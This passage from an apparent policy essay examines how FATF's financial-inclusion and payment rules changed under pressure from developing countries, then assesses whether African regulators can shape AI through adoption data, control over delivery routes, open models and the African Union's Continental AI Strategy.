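Countries outside FATF have gained more access to its meetings. In October 2024 FATF began inviting guest countries from regions with few members, for a year at a time, starting with Senegal and the Cayman Islands. Kenya joined them in February 2025, at the meeting where FATF changed Recommendation 1 (FATF, 2025). Kenya was on the grey list at the time, and it joined after the public consultation had closed, too late to have much effect on the draft. Nigeria became a guest in October 2025, at the meeting where FATF removed it from the grey list.

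In June 2026 FATF made AFI an observer, which gives it access to discussions but no part in decisions. FATF (2026) expects AFI to help countries apply the standards in a way that supports inclusion, whereas AFI looks forward to contributing the views of developing countries' regulators to FATF's priorities. Under FATF's description, AFI would mostly be helping rule-takers. At the same meeting FATF started a group in which its president consults the chairs of the regional bodies on strategy. This could in time give African governments another way to raise objections early.

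### The payment rules that went the other way

In June 2025, at the same meeting that adopted the inclusion guidance, FATF revised Recommendation 16, which sets out the information that must accompany a payment. Messages for payments above $1,000 or €1,000 between people in different countries must include a standard set of details, consisting of name, address and date of birth (FATF, 2025). Companies must also use tools that protect against fraud and error, such as checks that the recipient's name matches the account. The changes take effect by the end of 2030.

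CGAP had warned that some poor people cannot easily supply these details. FATF responded with provisions for people who have no official identity document or formal address, but CGAP thinks these people may still have trouble when a company tries to verify their information.

Its objection to the $1,000 threshold went unanswered. A Malawian working in Johannesburg who sends $150 home should face lighter requirements, because the amount is far below the threshold. But according to CGAP, large banks do not use the exemption for payments abroad, because the rule's design has led countries to apply it differently. A bank that operates in dozens of countries would rather collect full information from every sender.

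CGAP also wanted instant payments, which move money between accounts within seconds, to get the same exemption as card purchases. Suppose a Ugandan shopkeeper buys $1,200 of cloth from a Kenyan wholesaler. Lighter rules apply if she pays by card, because she is buying goods, but the full rules apply if she pays by instant transfer. This favours card companies over newer payment systems, including ones that poor countries have built.

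FATF's members had reasons for refusing. Instant payments are new, and a customer who is tricked into making one usually cannot reverse it. CGAP accepts that the risks of instant payments are not fully known and expects FATF to return to the question. In June 2026 FATF (2026) published draft guidance that includes examples for mobile money, and asked whether the guidance had enough examples for countries with less capacity. It also asked how companies could verify a sender's address from independent sources, which is hard where streets have no names. But the guidance cannot change what the revised Recommendation requires.

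### Why FATF changed its mind

Mobile money gave regulators a working example they could point to when arguing for financial inclusion. When the Dutch presidency took up that argument, M-Pesa was two years old, had millions of customers, and recorded small transfers once made in cash. Winn wrote that the success of Kenya and the Philippines had made mobile money a "game-changing strategy" for reaching people without bank accounts. But when FATF announced the change to Recommendation 1, it referred to the 1.4 billion people without a bank account and to its 2021 review, and did not mention Kenya or mobile money.

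Pressure from the G20 explains some of what followed. Its Global Partnership for Financial Inclusion published recommendations to the standard-setting bodies in October 2011, and in September 2013 the G20's leaders called on those bodies to keep inclusion in their work. The partnership's *Global Standard-Setting Bodies and Financial Inclusion* (2016) reports that the bodies had acted on most of the recommendations. Staff of CGAP and the World Bank drafted most of that report, so they were partly reporting on the success of their own advice. G20 pressure doesn't explain how the change began, because FATF had issued its first guidance on inclusion four months before the 2011 recommendations.

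Donors had influence throughout. The Gates Foundation funded AFI in its early years, and its staff contributed to the 2016 paper. Queen Máxima of the Netherlands, the UN's advocate for inclusive finance, was one of the two people who invited AFI's committee to Basel. Without this money and these contacts, a deputy governor from Malawi would have had little chance of addressing the heads of the world's financial standard-setters. But the donors did not invent the regulators' case. Kenya's central bank had approved M-Pesa before AFI existed, and AFI had been independent for nine years when Recommendation 1 changed.

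The Mexican presidency of 2024 to 2026 best explains why financial inclusion moved from guidance into a binding text. FATF had left it mostly to guidance for more than a decade, and Mexico's Elisa de Anda Madrazo made it a priority. AFI thanked the Mexican presidency for AFI's observer status. Mexico had also held the presidency in June 2011, when FATF adopted the first guidance on inclusion, and an official from its banking regulator was acting chair of AFI's committee in 2014. Mexico is a middle-income country with many people outside the banking system, so its role is a form of influence by developing countries, although Mexico was already a FATF member.

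Banks also wanted the change. The Wolfsberg Group's complaints supported the same change as AFI's, and AFME, which represents companies in Europe's financial markets, told FATF that it broadly supported the new wording. Simpler checks cost banks less, and a clear rule protects them from penalties.

The change to Recommendation 1 does well on only one part of the three-part test, the result. Late adopters supplied much of the experience, and AFI argued for them, but Dutch officials, the G20 and CGAP did at least as much to turn that experience into a proposal. The evidence is weakest on opposition. Governments and banks broadly agreed that simpler checks for poor customers were a good idea, whereas European governments openly resisted the African and Arab request for the 700 MHz band. FATF's members did see a danger in instant payments, and they turned the reformers down on that issue.

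The rule changed, and the roughly 200 countries and territories committed to the Recommendations must now follow it. It is too early to tell whether regulators will behave differently. By June 2026 FATF had adopted reports in its new round of assessments on Belgium, Malaysia, Austria, Italy, Singapore, Canada and Türkiye, but none on an African country. CGAP observed in 2025 that countries had been reluctant to classify anything as low-risk. FATF has tried to reduce one cause of this, and the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* (2025) reports a new mechanism for dealing with unintended harms while a country is in the grey-list process. Even so, a regulator in a grey-listed country must encourage simpler checks while convincing foreign assessors that it is strict, and strictness is easier to demonstrate.

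## Whether AI gives late adopters the same openings

Safaricom had to consult Kenya's central bank before it launched M-Pesa. When the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people in Kenya and Nigeria could use it straight away on phones they already owned, and no African regulator had approved it. AI reached them much sooner than mobile phones had, but without the consultation before launch that had let Kenya set conditions for mobile money.

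### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or code. These figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026):

| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
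| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Egypt | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| Ghana and Nigeria | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Tanzania and Uganda | 6.4% | 7.6% |

In the second quarter of 2026, average AI adoption rose to 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap had grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in about a year.

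Ghana and Nigeria have the same figure because Microsoft has too little data to estimate either one. It gives such countries their region's average, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains. Twelve West African countries share the 10.1%, and 29 African countries share four figures. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether Nigerians use AI more than Ghanaians do.

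### Why the estimates disagree

Microsoft's researchers start from computers that run Windows. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the formula:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × mobile scaling factor

Suppose that 20% of Windows users in a country visit AI sites and that 20% of its people have a computer. Multiplying the two gives 4% of the population. If phones carry three times as much web traffic as computers there, the researchers assume that another 12% use AI on phones. They then subtract the people they have probably counted twice (4% of 12%, or about 0.5%) to get 15.5%.

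Microsoft has observed only the first 4%. In a country where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends on assuming that phone owners use AI as often as computer owners do, which Misra and colleagues concede is difficult to check. The estimate could be too high because computer owners in poor countries tend to be richer and better educated, or too low because it misses people who use AI inside a messaging app and never visit an AI site.

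A survey by the research company GWI ranks Kenya first in the world, with 97.5% of online adults using AI in the past month. Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* explains that this is far above Microsoft's 8.7% because GWI surveys only people who are already online and counts the AI summaries above Google's search results. GWI also counts AI built into office software, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*. Kenyans online may well encounter AI every month, but far fewer open a chatbot.

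OpenAI reports a trend that looks like the opposite of Microsoft's. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that weekly users have grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, relative to where each region started. *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person and concludes that the adoption gap is closing. Relative growth favours a country that starts low. If use rises from 1% to 4% in one country and from 20% to 40% in another, the first has grown faster in relative terms, but the gap has widened from 19 points to 36. On Microsoft's figures, the Northern rate was 1.75 times the Southern rate in early 2025 and 1.78 times in mid-2026, so use in the South has grown at roughly the same rate as in the North without catching up.

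The *Economic Index* from Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means the two shares match. In September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic found that 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% higher use. At that rate, a country with half the income per person of another would use Claude about 38% less. Claude is popular with programmers, which probably lowers the scores of countries that have few of them.

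No company's data covers every country. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which uses data from all three companies, has complete figures for 114 countries from Anthropic, 106 from Microsoft and 88 from OpenAI. The missing countries are often the poorest.

### A shorter lag than phones

Mobile phones had an average adoption lag of 14 years. Fourteen years after Africa's first mobile service opened, the continent had only about one subscription for every 50 people. A little over three years after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft's estimate of AI use in West Africa was already 10.1%. AI could spread this quickly because people needed no new network or device.

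AI use is still light, as it was for earlier technologies. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites research by Comin and Hobijn showing that countries adopt a technology sooner if they already use its predecessors and have workers able to absorb it. Microsoft's data fit that finding. They show that 70.1% of people in the North and 48.2% in the South have basic digital skills. Dividing the AI figures by these shares gives about 39% of skilled people using AI in the North and 32% in the South. This gap is much smaller than the one between whole populations, so most of the difference in AI use comes from the difference in digital skills. South Africa is a partial exception, since nearly 80% of its people are online but only 23% use generative AI.

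The short lag matters for rule-making because AI, unlike GSM, has arrived while governments and committees are still arguing over its rules.

### What made influence possible before

Four conditions helped late adopters in the earlier cases:

- A national licence over the provider. Safaricom needed its central bank's consent.
- A use that arose locally. Kenyans wanted to send money home, which Vodafone had not planned for.
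- A forum where poorer states have votes. The vote that Nigeria could threaten at the ITU gave Europe a reason to settle over the 700 MHz band.
- Makers who gain by serving the new market. Phone companies and manufacturers wanted African customers.

No case met all four conditions. Kenya's rules spread without any vote, and African and Arab states won the 700 MHz band without a new use of their own. Three or four cases are too few to prove that any one condition is necessary, but each condition can be checked against AI.

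### What a regulator can refuse

AI reaches users by four main routes, and a regulator has a different amount of control over each.

| Route | What a regulator in Nairobi or Accra can refuse | What it cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign app or website | Access over local networks | Use through a virtual private network; a new version of the model |
| Programming interface | Use by a local bank, clinic or phone company | Changes to the model, or its withdrawal by the owner |
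| Foreign cloud service | Storage of certain data abroad | Export rules of the supplier's own government |
| Open-weight model on local computers | Use by a licensed business | The model's release; private copies |

When a student in Accra uses a chatbot through an app or website, a data centre abroad produces the answer, so the chatbot's owner needs no mast, spectrum licence or office in Ghana. The data protection laws of Ghana and Kenya apply on paper to foreign companies that handle their residents' data, but neither regulator can easily collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in its country.

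A government can order its phone companies to block a site, as Kenya did with the messaging app Telegram during school exams in 2023 and 2024. Blocking can also win concessions from a company. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it a month later, after adding an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. But Italy is a rich market inside the European Union, and OpenAI had reason to fear that other European regulators would follow. If Ghana blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose few paying customers, while Ghanaian students would be without a tool they use for schoolwork.

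Regulators have had more success against companies with staff or many customers in their country. In August 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for eye scans. Its staff were scanning Kenyans in shopping centres, where police could reach them. In 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million over its handling of Nigerians' data on WhatsApp. A tribunal upheld the fine the next year, and Meta warned that it might withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, a threat available to any company that depends less on a country than the country depends on it.

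A programming interface lets a local company's software send text to a foreign model and receive the reply. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used one of OpenAI's models this way to check clinicians' decisions during patient visits. Regulators can block many such uses because the clinic or bank needs a local licence. The Central Bank of Kenya could forbid banks from letting a foreign model decide who gets a loan, and Ghana's central bank could do the same for mobile money companies.

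Neither can examine the model itself unless its owner agrees, and they may also lack the staff to do so. CIPESA, an African organisation that works on internet policy, finds in *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition* that Kenya's regulators cannot adequately audit sophisticated AI systems and that the country has no clear licensing framework for their developers. A model's owner can also refuse customers for its own reasons. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate, which would include one in Nairobi.

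A company can also run an AI model in the cloud, on rented computers in someone else's data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have their sub-Saharan data centres mainly in South Africa, so a Kenyan or Ghanaian company usually rents abroad. Kenya's data protection law allows the government to require that some kinds of data stay on servers in the country. Complying with such a rule is expensive where local servers are scarce.

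Control over AI hardware starts with the supply of chips, which the United States can restrict. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including every African country. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, and African governments had no part in either decision.

**Open-weight models.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, as a file that anyone can download. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models this way, and it gained ground in Africa in the second half of 2025, according to The Decoder. A regulator cannot recall a published file. But unlike with the other routes, the model stays the same until the local user replaces it. The Bank of Ghana could test the exact file that a bank runs, and nobody abroad could alter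 it or switch it off.

Large models need expensive equipment. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 GB of memory, and engineers can compress it to about 4 GB, which fits on a laptop. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights, so even at one byte each it needs 671 GB. That takes nine of the 80 GB chips that many AI data centres use, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars new. A small business in Accra can therefore run a small model on its own computer but will probably rent a large one, which brings back the problems of relying on the cloud.

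### China's draft export controls

China supplies many of the best open models, so its government's decisions matter to anyone who relies on them. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

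A Kenyan who uses DeepSeek's website would not notice China's new export rules for AI technology, and a bank in Nairobi that has already downloaded an open model could keep it. But a Chinese company would need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model on servers in Kenya. The developer of a future open release might need permission too, though through an easier procedure. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

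Open models thus let a late adopter keep the version it has, but they don't guarantee access to the next one. A country that built its health advice service on a 2026 model could still run it in 2030, but the model would be badly out of date by then.

### Uses that arose locally

Poorer countries use AI differently from richer ones, but the difference is one of degree. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) covers 686,722 conversations by 54,841 early users. Schooling was the most prominent use across countries, and its share was larger in lower-income countries, while the share of leisure rose with income. Students in rich countries also use chatbots for homework, and their education ministries have plenty of experience of their own. By contrast, in 2009 Kenya's central bank had two years of records on mobile money, a service that hardly existed elsewhere.

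Togo comes closer to that. During the pandemic in 2020, its government wanted to send emergency cash by mobile money but had no register of who was poor. Researchers surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living standards and trained a model to predict poverty from phone records. They then applied the model to millions of subscribers, and the programme paid those the model ranked as poorest. Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, estimate that this wrongly left out 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the location-based methods the government was considering. A full social register would have done better still.

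The idea depended on widespread mobile phones and mobile money, and few rich countries would have needed it. It also raised questions that data protection authorities elsewhere may not have faced, such as whether the state may read subscribers' records to decide who gets help and how someone can appeal a score. Many of the researchers worked at American universities, so, like M-Pesa, it was partly foreign.

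Mobile money companies had been scoring customers for longer. M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that Safaricom and a Kenyan bank launched in 2012, sets a new customer's credit limit from records of phone and M-Pesa use. This lets people without a bank account or payslip borrow, but they cannot easily challenge a wrong score. Providers also use AI to flag suspicious transfers and answer customers' questions. Central banks already license these companies, so fraud detection and credit scoring are the uses of AI where African regulators have both the legal power and the most experience.

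Penda Health's clinics may offer Kenya another opening. OpenAI and Penda studied 39,849 patient visits and found that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Few health regulators have had a trial of that size in ordinary clinics to learn from. But Kenya does not yet have most of the world's clinical AI users, whereas it had most of the world's mobile money users in 2009.

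### Votes

Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and poorer countries are a large majority there. But its resolutions on AI do not bind companies, and AI developers need nothing from the Assembly. Even powerful countries needed an agreement on radio because signals interfere across borders, whereas neighbouring countries can run different chatbots without disturbing each other.

Some harms from AI, such as cyberattacks and fraud, cross borders, which gives the leading countries a reason to seek agreement. But they can seek it among themselves, because a handful of countries and companies develop the most capable models. AI meets this condition least well of the four.

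### Who gains by serving the new market

Cheap phones came to Africa because a manufacturer could make money on a $30 handset. A chatbot provider has to pay for the computing power behind each answer, so a free user in Lagos costs it about as much as one in Berlin, and is less likely to buy a subscription or attract advertisers. OpenAI offers a free plan and a cheap one, which bring it data, regular users and future customers, but it would lose little money if it served West Africa badly.

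According to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, countries whose languages are common in AI training data have adopted generative AI at about twice the rate of the others. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea, which Microsoft links to better models in Japanese and Korean. Both are rich markets that AI companies wanted. Sub-Saharan Africa has more than a thousand languages, but only Swahili and Yoruba are among the 14 in MMMLU, a test that developers use to compare models across languages.

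African phone companies have a stronger motive to support African languages, since their customers already call in them. In late 2024 Orange, the French operator with large African businesses, said it would adapt Meta's Llama and OpenAI's speech model Whisper to Wolof and Pulaar, two West African languages. A year later, operators including MTN, Airtel, Orange and Vodacom agreed to develop African language models with local AI companies and researchers, in a project the GSMA coordinated. In September 2025 the Nigerian government and the local company Awarri released N-ATLaS, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further trained to handle Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English.

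Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, for the same reason that adding a local feature to a common phone standard is cheaper than creating a local standard. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends adapting models, arguing that developing economies gain most from affordable "small AI" for particular tasks and local languages. But countries that adapt a model depend on whoever publishes it. N-ATLaS, for example, inherits whatever Meta put into Llama, including Meta's choices about what the model should refuse to answer.

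Local computing power is growing too, from almost nothing. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in March 2025 that it would build what it called Africa's first AI factory, a data centre with chips from the American company Nvidia. It planned to start with about 3,000 chips in South Africa, then add sites in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The American company xAI had around 200,000 chips in Memphis that year. Three thousand chips are enough to adapt open models and run them for many customers, but not to develop a frontier model.

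A data centre in the country gives regulators more leverage than its size suggests, because it needs land, electricity and a business licence, and its owner cannot leave quickly. Nvidia gains from selling to Cassava, so this condition holds better for chips than for chatbots, though the American government can still restrict the sales.

Competition also helps a little. Just as African and Arab countries could threaten to buy Asian equipment for the 700 MHz band, an African government that dislikes an American company's terms can now turn to a Chinese open model. The threat is weaker than it was with phones because the American company would lose little revenue, but the US government might care about losing influence.

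### The "structural advantage" claim

Some people think late adopters are better placed to govern AI than the countries that lead it. SAS, an American software company, and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, make this case in *Constraint to Capability*, a December 2025 report announced in SAS's *New report reveals how emerging markets could hold ‘structural advantage’*. They argue that many countries in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia can design AI rules from scratch because they have no decades-old digital systems and few overlapping regulations to work around. SAS sells AI software and tools for managing it, so it benefits when governments and companies buy new systems.

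The reasoning resembles Gerschenkron's, and it fits Kenya's central bank, which had no old law on phone payments to work around. SAS compares AI with the way places without landlines moved straight to mobile phones. But those countries could decide only on licences and prices, not on the phone standard.

Ghana and Nigeria also started with no existing rules for mobile money, and the early rules they wrote held it back. Kenya did better by writing its law after receiving monthly figures from Safaricom for years. An AI regulator that cannot audit a model and gets no figures from its owner would write rules much as Ghana did in 2008.

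SAS concedes that these countries lack infrastructure and computing power and that skilled people emigrate. Its announcement gives two main examples, India's plan to teach the basics of AI in schools and Rwanda's Digital Ambassadors Programme, which extends digital skills to remote communities. Both teach people to use technology rather than set rules for AI, and SAS does not name a country that has copied an AI rule from India or Rwanda.

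## The African Union's AI strategy

A single African government has little leverage over an AI company in California, but many governments with a common position might have more. In July 2024 the foreign ministers of the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, met in Accra and adopted a Continental AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030. They wanted it to guide national policies and strengthen Africa's position in negotiations at the United Nations.

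### Five years of drafting

The AU's communications ministers first asked for work on a common African position on AI in 2019, at a meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) traces what happened next. A working group chaired by Egypt did not meet until February 2021. In May 2022 it emerged that the AU's development agency and an expert panel were overseeing a draft, but it was unclear whether this was part of the same effort. The communications ministers approved an outline in November 2023. In February 2024 the Executive Council, made up of foreign ministers, told the AU Commission, the AU's permanent staff in Addis Ababa, to speed up work on the full strategy.

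The AU Commission was in a hurry because UN members in New York were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that also covered AI. The UN members had a first draft in April 2024 and planned to adopt the final version that September. The Commission held online consultations in April, had a draft strategy in May and took the final text to a ministers' meeting in Accra in July. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then the Commission's chair, told the ministers that the strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would serve as "advocacy instruments" in the UN talks. Yilma and Wodajo, who quote the speech, call the drafting rushed and opaque.

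Organisations from outside Africa helped with the strategy. In the *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the African Union Commission thanks UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for technical and financial support. In the final *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), it thanks UNESCO only for technical support. Neither version gives the amount of financial support or explains the change. The final version lists several UNESCO staff as contributors.

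The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, also met AU officials and the strategy's drafters in March 2024, and later described the meeting as a chance to inform their work. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that much of the strategy follows the principles of Western organisations. UNESCO is a partial exception, because African states are members and helped adopt its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which the strategy draws on heavily.

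### What changed between May and July

| Subject | May 2024 draft | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Recommends effective regulation of AI surveillance, especially where it harms the work of people defending others' rights | Lists illegal surveillance as a threat but drops the recommendation |
| Effect of foreign AI | May undermine "democratic sovereignty" | May undermine "national sovereignty" |
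| People at risk of discrimination | Summary names migrants, children, disabled people and ethnic minorities | Summary leaves out ethnic minorities |
| Foreign laws to learn from | No examples | Names EU, Canadian and British rules |
| Who leads in global talks | A new African Alliance on AI, acting as a political bloc | The AU Commission |
| Barriers to attending talks | Travel costs and visas | Travel costs |
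| Price | "ZZZ million", a placeholder | No figure |

The most important change was to drop the recommendation on surveillance. The governments that approved the final text had an obvious interest in removing it, because following it would have meant regulating their own police and security services. The AU replaced it with one on protecting children online and strengthened some other protections, for instance by asking for AI systems whose decisions people can explain.

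On international cooperation, the AU gave up the idea of a separate bloc, perhaps partly because of its own rules. In February 2024, its Executive Council recalled a 2022 moratorium on new structures and told ministerial committees not to adopt any structures or budgets that had not gone through the proper process (African Union, *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees*, 2024). Under the final strategy, the Commission oversees a "coordination mechanism" that brings together member states, regional economic communities and AU bodies. The Commission would organise workshops before major global events so that African governments could agree on common positions.

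The final text also refers governments to three foreign examples. Yilma and Wodajo point out that two were poor choices because Canada had not enacted its AI bill and Britain had no general AI regulation.

### What is in the strategy

The AU groups its plans into five focus areas:

- using AI to benefit Africans, especially in farming, health, education, public services and adaptation to climate change;
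- reducing the risks of AI;
- building infrastructure, computing power, datasets and skills;
- cooperating within Africa and with other regions;
- attracting public and private investment.

One chapter adds governance and regulation as a sixth. Fifteen action areas spell out the plans in more detail.

The AU recommends governing AI in several layers. If a public hospital in Lusaka wanted to buy software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, the government would first apply existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. It would then look for gaps, perhaps a lack of rules for approving AI as a medical device or for buying it with public money. A national AI strategy would set the priorities. Independent reviewers would assess the software's likely effects on patients, and a public register would list the software, any incidents involving it, and a way to complain.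 African researchers would study whether the rules were working.

The AU also wants bodies above the national level, including an advisory board to help governments and an independent ethics board. The ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems with a significant effect on African societies. A university in Nairobi might submit its plans voluntarily, but the strategy gives the board no power to require applications from the university or from a company in San Francisco.

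The AU treats safety mainly as security. It describes a safe system as one that unauthorised people cannot get into, that does not leak data, and whose operators find and fix breaches quickly. Its list of threats, taken from a British government paper, covers digital crimes such as fraud and cyberattacks, damage to politics from fake media, and physical harm as AI enters infrastructure and weapons. The AU adds the danger of military escalation. If an AI system wrongly predicts an attack, a government may put its forces on alert and its neighbour may respond in kind, so that each side's preparations seem to confirm the other's fears.

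The strategy calls for an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety and an annual African conference on the subject. It also calls for the Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates about the "existential risks" of AI. But it contains no test that a model has to pass before anyone uses it.

The first phase covers 2025 and 2026, when the AU and governments are to set up institutions, write national strategies, raise money and train officials. The AU will review progress in 2027 and begin the main projects in 2028.

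### What binds member states

The strategy does not bind any government. Under AU rules, the Executive Council can issue regulations and directives, which are binding, or recommendations and declarations, which are not. In Accra, according to Yilma and Wodajo, it "requested" three things of member states:

- to support the strategy and the African Digital Compact;
- to have their UN diplomats argue for the compact's recommendations;
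- to take an active part in global talks on AI and promote the strategy there.

Two of the three requests were about diplomacy. In the strategy itself, the AU leaves governments with the "ultimate" responsibility for "domesticating" it. Domesticating a treaty usually means passing laws, but here it seems to mean writing a national AI strategy.

Three other AU-wide texts also bear on AI, and their legal force varies:

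| Text | Date | Legal force | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | Adopted 2014, in force June 2023 | Treaty that binds states that ratify it | 15 ratifications when it took effect |
| AU Data Policy Framework | 2022 | Guidance | Executive Council endorsement, with no ratification needed |
| Continental AI Strategy | July 2024 | Guidance, with requests to states | Executive Council adoption, with no ratification needed |
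| Africa Declaration on AI | April 2025 | Political pledge | Signatures from almost all AU states and the AU |

The Malabo Convention covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime. It also protects people from important decisions based only on automated processing of their data, which could include a phone lender's refusal of credit. The convention took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect, and South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya were not among the 15. Yilma and Wodajo note that African states meanwhile passed laws modelled on European ones. They expect the same to happen with AI, because the strategy gives governments no clear model of their own to follow.

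The Data Policy Framework advises governments on managing data and sharing it across borders, and the AI strategy relies on it for both. The AU wants a further agreement on sending data abroad for AI, in line with the framework and the convention.

The Africa Declaration on AI, signed in Kigali in April 2025, promises an African scientific panel to study the risks and benefits of AI, though UN members had already agreed to create a global one. It also proposes a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Nearly every AU state signed the declaration at a two-day summit, whereas only 15 had ratified the Malabo Convention after nine years. African governments, like governments elsewhere, readily sign texts that require nothing of them.

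The African Continental Free Trade Area's protocol on digital trade, which has annexes on AI and data transfers, might offer a middle course. Like the convention, it binds states that ratify it, but states would have a commercial reason to do so.

### What the AU has delivered

The strategy's first phase is almost over, and most of its visible results are documents, appointments and pledges. The AU's development agency published an AI roadmap in February 2025, but Yilma and Wodajo found that it made only general recommendations on governance. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, set up an Africa AI Council in 2025, separate from the advisory board the AU plans.

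In May 2026 the AU named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its champion for AI and digital health. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* asks whether the AU has the institutions to turn such an appointment into binding policy. A champion can raise AI with other heads of government but has no inspectors and no power to make anyone comply.

The AU also promised an African AI readiness index and an online dashboard to show each country's progress, but there is little public sign of either. The 2027 review is supposed to judge what has worked, and without these tools the reviewers would have to rely on governments' own reports or on foreign rankings such as the one by the consultancy Oxford Insights, which put Mauritius first in the region in 2023.

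Funding is the strategy's biggest weakness. The AU wants AI in Africa to depend mainly on African governments and companies, so that the continent keeps control of it. But according to the African Union's *Decisions* (2024), from the same Accra meeting, foreign partners were to pay for 77.5% of the AU's own programmes in 2025. For the Commission, which has to carry out the strategy, the figure was about 87% ($140 million of $161 million). The $60 billion fund proposed in Kigali would be about 100 times the AU's 2025 budget.

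Even attending meetings is expensive for the AU. The ministers in Accra took about $1 million from its reserves to pay for its participation in that year's meetings of the G20, the group of large economies it had joined in 2023. They did not approve a proposed G20 coordination unit, and told the Commission to follow due process.

Others have offered money on their own terms. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. iAfrica (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi organisation that works on digital law, and the French development agency AFD proposed a $200 million fund to help African governments regulate AI. The two organisations found that African countries had become much better at regulating but had gained no meaningful influence over global AI rules. The Lawyers Hub's founder, Linda Bonyo, had contributed to the AU strategy.

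### What 99 documents show

In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025), a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, analyses 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, quoting them year by year to show how the AU's language on AI changed. He doesn't explain how he chose or coded the documents, so his findings are better evidence of how the AU talks about AI than of what African governments have done.

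In 2017 the AU called AI "the last invention of humanity" and expected it to integrate all industries. By 2021 the AU was discussing practical uses, such as an app that diagnoses crop diseases from a photograph. By 2024 it was asking governments for strategies in particular sectors.

Turobov's "strategic paradox" is that the AU makes ambitious plans without the infrastructure for them. About 590 million Africans had no electricity in 2024, and 37% of the population used the internet. The AU acknowledges these figures and treats them as a reason to act, hoping that a bold plan will attract money and create institutions. Turobov finds that most of the documents are broad digital policies or communiqués. Their mandates are not binding, their drafts overlap and coordination is fragmented. He suggests judging the AU by the targets it set for 2025.

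The AU has also taken positions that are more distinctive than its general strategy. It has repeatedly warned that AI threatens journalists through surveillance and disinformation, and Turobov thinks the AU could lead the world on rules for press freedom. It has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, after reporting that armed groups in Africa already use drones and that warring parties in Libya have used autonomous weapons. Many governments outside Africa have been more hesitant.

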